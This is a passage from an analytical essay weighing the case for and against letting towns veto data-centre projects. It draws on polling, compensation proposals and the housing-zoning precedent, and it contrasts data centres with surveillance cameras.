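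Lundry thinks the cost of living matters most. Voters can't vote down grocery prices, but they can vote down a campus they expect to raise their power bills. Higher electricity bills were the top worry about data centres in the October poll, at 23 per cent. But in the Harvard survey, the link between expected electricity prices and support fell by about half once the researchers allowed for views on pollution, jobs and growth. Expected quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor. That result is less decisive than it looks, because people who already dislike data centres may simply say that one would make life worse.

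Some opponents have vandalised Flock cameras (Anderson, 2026, *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*), and officials who voted for data centres have received death threats. An official who votes out of fear cannot freely consent on a town's behalf.

### The case for a local veto

The neighbours of a data centre live with its noise and share its water supply, while its users are spread across the world. A veto gives the town bargaining power, because a developer that needs the town's agreement has a reason to pay for quieter fans, a water main or a wider buffer. Without a veto, the town depends on what the zoning rules require.

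Opinion research suggests that a local veto would not block every project. Third Way, a centrist think tank, found that Americans would support data centres if their communities gained substantially and did not bear the costs. Support for state-wide moratoriums weakens when companies promise to cover related electricity costs and reduce local environmental damage (Chalfant 2026, *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*). Tax revenue was the most popular reason to support a project in Heatmap's October poll.

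The National Security Institute asked people who did not support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000. Paying that to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million, or 3 per cent of the $8 billion that developers planned to spend on the campus in Janesville, Wisconsin. About 17 per cent of those surveyed already supported a data centre. If half of the rest accepted $10,000, support would reach nearly 60 per cent, enough to win a referendum.

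However, people may not do what they say they would in a survey, and 22 per cent of non-supporters wanted more than $1 million. The institute also asked only non-supporters about money, so it could not detect the effect Frey and Oberholzer-Gee found, in which payment lost the support of people who had been willing to accept the project without it.

Secrecy and weak trust strengthen the case for local consent. Gizmodo argues that people feel betrayed when local representatives, whom they tend to trust more than members of Congress, approve projects behind closed doors. A right to refuse lets people negotiate with a company they don't trust, because they can walk away. But a council's veto does little for residents if its members have signed non-disclosure agreements, and residents then need early disclosure or a vote of their own.

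The argument from concentrated harm also does not fully justify a town-wide vote, because it supports a veto for the people living beside the site, who may be a few dozen households in a town of 20,000. In a town-wide vote, everyone else can accept money for a project whose noise those households will have to live with. They need a separate protection whatever the town decides, such as an offer to buy their homes at their pre-project value.

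### The case against a local veto

Supporters of data centres say that a town that refuses one ignores benefits to the whole country. Daniel Castro, president of the think tank ITIF, compares data centres with highways and says a country "cannot lead the world in AI while opposing the infrastructure" behind it. The comparison is revealing because American governments built many highways through neighbourhoods that had no power to refuse them.

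The argument for overriding local consent would be stronger if the public wanted data centres built, just not nearby. YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) reports an August poll in which only 20 per cent of Americans said that building new data centres was good for the country and 51 per cent said it was bad. Voters can underrate something they use every day, and the race with China may matter more than they think. Those are reasons to persuade the country, or for Congress to decide openly, but they don't show that any particular town should lose its say. Competing nationally requires enough sites, so local vetoes do serious damage only if too few towns volunteer.

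Housing is a more worrying precedent. For decades American towns have used zoning to block new homes. Each refusal seemed reasonable to existing residents, but together they raised rents for people who would have moved in and had no vote. *Who Participates in Local Government?* (Einstein, Palmer and Glick, 2019) found that speakers at planning meetings in the Boston area were older, more often homeowners and overwhelmingly opposed to new housing. California and other states have since limited towns' power to refuse homes.

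The comparison with housing holds only partly. Polls and referendums show that opposition to data centres extends well beyond the people who attend meetings. Much computing can also happen hundreds of miles from its users, while a family needs a home near its work. One town's refusal of a data centre therefore harms the country much less than a refusal to build homes, although the harm from hundreds of refusals could add up.

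A veto may also push projects towards poorer places. In the National Security Institute's survey, the median rebate that non-supporters wanted was $10,000 in households earning less than $75,000 a year, and $50,000 in those earning more than $150,000. If developers go where consent costs least, they will go to towns where people most need the money and are therefore less free to refuse than people in richer towns.

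Maine's governor vetoed a state-wide moratorium on data centres because of a project in Jay, a former mill town. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) reports that Jay had already approved the project and that the governor would have signed the bill if it had exempted the town. Anyone who would let a town refuse a data centre needs a reason to override Jay's approval. State-wide minimum standards would protect poor towns like Jay better than refusing data centres on their behalf, because a developer could not pay a town to waive limits on noise or pollution.

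Finally, critics say that public fear of data centres goes beyond the evidence. The Washington Examiner's *Panic! At the Data Center* blames "misinformation and social panic" and points out that Loudoun County has had data centres for decades and is among the richest counties in the country. It also cites Heatmap polling in which people were more willing to accept a coal plant nearby than an AI data centre. That preference makes little sense if judged only on air pollution. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* found that few people say they know a lot about data centres.

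Some fears about data centres are exaggerated, especially about water at ordinary sites, but PJM's capacity prices and the turbines in Southaven show that others are not. Loudoun was also prosperous before most of its data centres arrived, and its wealth is weak evidence of what life is like beside a gigawatt campus. Poor information weakens the claim that a vote reflects informed consent, but the remedy is to publish the project's water use, noise and tax terms early. Developers who keep those figures secret have weak grounds for complaining that voters don't know them.

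### A cost to neighbours and a power over people

Data centres mainly impose physical and financial burdens, most of which can be measured and reduced with money. Plate readers give police power over the people they record, and compensating drivers would not stop an officer from looking up a former partner. Compensation is therefore a sensible part of consent to a data centre but almost irrelevant to consent to cameras.

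A town's approval is a weaker justification for cameras than for a data centre. A data centre's loud hum bothers everyone within earshot, but most drivers will never notice the cameras, and the serious harm falls on a few people, such as immigrants, women seeking abortions or people stalked by police officers. A majority can easily vote to accept a risk it doesn't expect to bear, and constitutional rights and limits on searches exist partly to protect people from such votes.

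A town's refusal of cameras is easier to defend than its refusal of a data centre. The town is usually the buyer, and turning down a purchase doesn't take property from a developer or computing capacity from the country. The main harm to outsiders is that police elsewhere may take longer to find a suspect, as happened in the Austin shooting spree. Refusing a data centre, however, may shift the project and some of its pollution to a neighbouring town that never voted on it.

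The distinction is imperfect. A company that provides a third or more of a county's budget gains influence over the county's politicians, even if it only wants a place for its servers. Money can also partly repair the harm caused by a misread licence plate, as Aurora's $1.9 million settlement did.
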